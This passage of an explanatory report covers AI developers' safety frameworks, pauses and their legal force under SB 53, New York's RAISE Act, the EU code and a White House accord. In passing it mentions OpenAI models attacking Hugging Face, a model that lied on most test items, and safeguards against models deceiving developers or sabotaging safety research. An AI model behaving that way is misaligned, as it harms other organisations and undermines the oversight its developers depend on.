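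These rules apply before anyone has decided that a model is Critical, which closes much of the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed. They are harder to assess as public commitments, because outsiders can understand "halt further development" but cannot watch OpenAI's monitors or read its internal reviews. OpenAI also calls full safety cases an aspiration, and its August announcements did not mention the clause about rivals. OpenAI now describes stricter practices, but it has not clearly made a stricter promise about what it will keep doing.

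### Reactions and costs

Several academics welcomed the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared it to a carmaker's decision to hold back a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Fazl Barez of Oxford called it "great news" but wanted independent oversight of such decisions. Denis Newman-Griffis of Sheffield was less impressed. He argued that the more companies talk about slowing down, the less actually changes, and that governments should set enforceable limits.

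Journalists were more inclined to treat the halts as moves in a contest. Axios wrote that OpenAI had blinked first, and that Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* pointed out that neither company was stopping and that both were moving toward stock market listings. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) was blunter, and took the plan to rewrite the framework as an admission that the rulebook was outdated. A company that updates its rules after an incident can thus expect some criticism even if the new rules are stricter.

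The delays were short. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after saying the model might be Critical, so that finding delayed the release by at most 27 days. The September pause lasted at most 11 days, and less for the runs that OpenAI stopped later. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, but its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed in November.

OpenAI says the new security work brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but gives no total. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) put the computing cost of investigating the attack at $4 million to $15 million. The monitoring may cost far more, because it adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used by the activity it watches. If OpenAI had a fixed supply of computing power and monitored everything it did, about 83 per cent would be left for the work. Over a year, the lost computing power would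 equal a halt of almost nine weeks, several times longer than either of the dated pauses.

OpenAI also says that it lost ground to competitors by pausing. On 1 December, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) described the company's proposal for common thresholds, at which every leading developer would have to show that its safeguards work before going further. The proposal does not yet specify where the first threshold should be or how a developer would pass it.

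## What the law adds to a published safety policy

Before 2026, an American AI company that broke its own safety policy faced little legal risk unless it had also deceived someone or written the promise into a contract. On 1 January 2026, a California law, SB 53, began requiring the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. So when OpenAI paused work on Astra in August, breaking its framework could have been illegal as well as embarrassing. But the law lets companies decide what to promise, so a company that fears a penalty can promise less.

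### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025), is strictest for companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which is the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The law covers models that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, commit cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human supervision, or evade human control.

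The framework must describe how the company sets its capability thresholds, chooses safeguards and uses outside assessors. With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows the framework, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

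A violation can cost up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. The law also protects employees responsible for assessing or managing these risks if they report violations, which outsiders might never notice.

SB 53 sets no minimum safeguards and does not require anyone to promise a pause. A company can drop a pause commitment if it publishes the change and gives a reason, and the law does not require the reason to be good. The law therefore makes it risky to break a promise openly or drop it silently, but does little to stop a company from revising its policy. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

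The fine is small compared with what a company might gain from an early release. In the earlier example, that gain was $50 million, while the expected penalty was $20 million, a one in ten chance of a public reaction costing $200 million. If the company expects the state to sue and win, it also expects that people will certainly notice the breach and accept that it was one. The chance of a full reaction then rises to one in four, and the expected penalty to $50 million. Adding the $1 million fine makes waiting slightly better for the company. Almost all of the deterrent comes from the publicity, and that deterrent depends on the company believing that the state will act.

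### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Polk summarises the main duty as to "implement, publish, and adhere to" a framework. Amendments in March 2026 brought the act closer to California's law and, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, cut the maximum penalties by 90 per cent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York also gave its financial regulator broad powers to write and enforce rules. The regulator might use those powers to make vague frameworks more specific.

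The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. They can show compliance by signing a voluntary code of practice. The code's safety chapter requires signatories to adopt a safety framework, follow it, and give the EU's AI Office the unredacted text and any updates. Unlike SB 53, the code includes a kind of pause commitment. A signatory may continue developing or releasing a model only if it judges the risks acceptable under criteria set in its own framework. A sample framework by METR (2025), based mainly on the safety chapter, has a section for that judgement.

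| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Who must follow a published framework | Large developers | Large developers | Developers that sign the code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
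| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and financial regulator | European Commission |

A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a European fine of €600 million, enough to outweigh the gain from many early releases. But the code lets the company write the criteria. A company can also decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025, and try to comply with the AI Act another way.

The American state laws may not last. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but it did not propose a federal requirement to have a safety framework. Congress was still deadlocked in September, but under its own terms, SB 53 will not apply if federal law overrides it.

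### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, saying companies would have to be "publicly accountable for the commitments made in their frameworks or face monetary penalties" and citing its own Responsible Scaling Policy as a practice the law would formalise. But shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties and said the Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy".

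The Responsible Scaling Policy still contained the commitment to pause at the time. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner, because it sets levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. She concludes that Anthropic's detailed promises are not legally binding and that the document that is legally binding is vague. Gallagher was writing for The Midas Project, which campaigns for stricter rules, but her account of the incentive is convincing. If a company thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of finishing a safeguard by June, it might announce June as a public goal to make its staff work harder. Its lawyers would be reluctant to put that date in a document the state can enforce, because the company would have a 30 per cent chance of violating it. They would probably suggest a later date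 or none.

Anthropic gives a more innocent reason in its voluntary policy, saying that it wants to focus on the most important risks without covering every legal obligation, and that it uses "catastrophic risk" in a plainer sense than California's definition. A $1 million fine would hardly worry a company of its size, though a court ruling that it had broken its own safety rules might.

Keeping the Responsible Scaling Policy separate from its legal framework probably made little difference when Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause in February 2026. SB 53 would have allowed the change even if the two had been one document, because Anthropic published the new text with its reasons. The separation would matter more if Anthropic broke a voluntary promise that was still in force. Even then, the law might apply in part, because it also bans false statements about how a company manages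 catastrophic risk. Those could include a claim by Anthropic to be following its voluntary policy when it knew it wasn't.

### The first complaint and the first lawsuits

The first known complaint under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "High" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the safeguards that its own safety framework required at that level. Those safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research.

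OpenAI replied that a model needed those safeguards only if it could also work independently over long periods, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode thought the original wording was clear. OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this independence and relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement.

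The dispute shows how a company can redefine its commitments even when a law requires it to follow its framework. OpenAI only had to explain what it had meant, without changing the text. If a court found the explanation wrong, OpenAI's good faith might excuse its statements about compliance, but the text of SB 53 contains no such exception for failing to comply. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

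Gallagher describes similar disputes at other companies. In its framework, Google promises new risk evaluations when an update materially improves a model's performance. In February 2026 an updated version of its Deep Think mode scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google said its evaluations of the older model still applied, and later added that it had also run further ones. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI promised not to release a model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later it released one that lied 71.9 per cent of the time, arguing that the limit did not apply to a coding model.

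California took firmer action after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. The Attorney General's office subpoenaed OpenAI for information and said it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In mid-November it sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The state also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News (*California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026).

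The state's lawsuit is a much more serious threat to OpenAI than the February complaint, but the two are hard to compare because the lawsuit followed an attack on another company, while the complaint was about missing safeguards. The state may have sued mainly because of the harm, and might have done so even if OpenAI had never published a framework.

### Deception and changes of mind

States can also use general consumer law. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman under its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, among other grounds. PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, a hundredth of California's maximum under SB 53. The total could be far larger if a court treated a misleading statement to many customers as many violations, since 100,000 violations at the full rate would come to $1 billion.

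Investors can sue over false statements too, but American courts distinguish statements of fact from puffery, meaning claims too vague or aspirational for a reasonable person to rely on. In 2017 a federal appeals court in San Francisco applied this distinction in a case against Hewlett-Packard. The company's chief executive, Mark Hurd, had promoted its code of conduct, then resigned in 2010 after an investigation found that he had broken it. The share price fell, and a pension fund sued on behalf of investors. The judges ruled against the fund, calling such a code "inherently aspirational". In their view, a company that publishes one states how its people should behave but doesn't guarantee that they will.

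A company that says it takes safety seriously probably can't be held liable for deception, because the claim is too vague to be proved false. "We tested this model for biological risks before release" can be proved false. A pledge to pause is also specific, but it is about the future, so it is usually deceptive only if the company did not mean it at the time. Suppose a company promises in January not to release a model until its safeguards are ready, then changes its mind in June. It has broken its word, but it probably hasn't deceived anyone unless its managers were already planning in January to release the model without them. If it kept advertising the promise after June, however, it would be misleading its customers.

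Deception law punishes a company more for dishonesty than for abandoning a pledge, which gives the company a reason to announce a change of policy instead of hiding it. SB 53 goes further because a company can violate it by breaking a promise it sincerely meant to keep. The risk of investor lawsuits will also grow as AI companies sell shares to the public, since buyers who lose money can compare what the company told them about safety with what its staff knew.

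### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. They agreed to monitor their models, give safety staff enough authority, accept outside assessments and have an independent board committee review their progress. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

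In December the signatories agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company must form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then.

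The accord brings back a form of the outside audit that California's legislators removed from SB 53. Its dates make some failures easy to spot, since anyone will be able to ask in January whether a company has an auditor. But the auditors have no deadline to finish, and companies are due to hire them a month before the standards must be in place. Gallagher warned in the spring that audits achieve little if the standards are weak, because a company will easily pass an audit against a document written to be easy to comply with.

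The accord could still have some legal effect. If a signatory falsely told the public that an auditor had approved its safeguards, a state could treat this as deception, even though joining the accord was voluntary. A company would run much less legal risk if it missed the deadline and said so.

### When companies promise together

A shared pledge can create a legal risk even if everyone keeps it. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. American antitrust law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain competition, and private plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses.

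The subscribers would have to show an agreement. Competitors may reach the same view independently and say so in public, so several chief executives calling for caution is weak evidence of a deal. Evidence that each had slowed down in return for a promise from the others would be much stronger.

Good intentions might not protect the companies if they made a deal. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. Their professional society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable. AI companies could argue that a joint safety standard is different from a ban on price competition, and courts allow many industry standards. An agreement to delay new products would be harder to defend than one on how to test them.

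Antitrust law complicates safety pledges because companies are most willing to wait when their rivals will wait too. A conditional promise such as "We will pause if you do" is easier to keep than an unconditional one, but it also looks more like an offer to a competitor. Companies can more safely ask a government to impose the limit on all of them. Antitrust law generally protects lobbying, and companies that stop because a law requires it have not made an agreement with each other.
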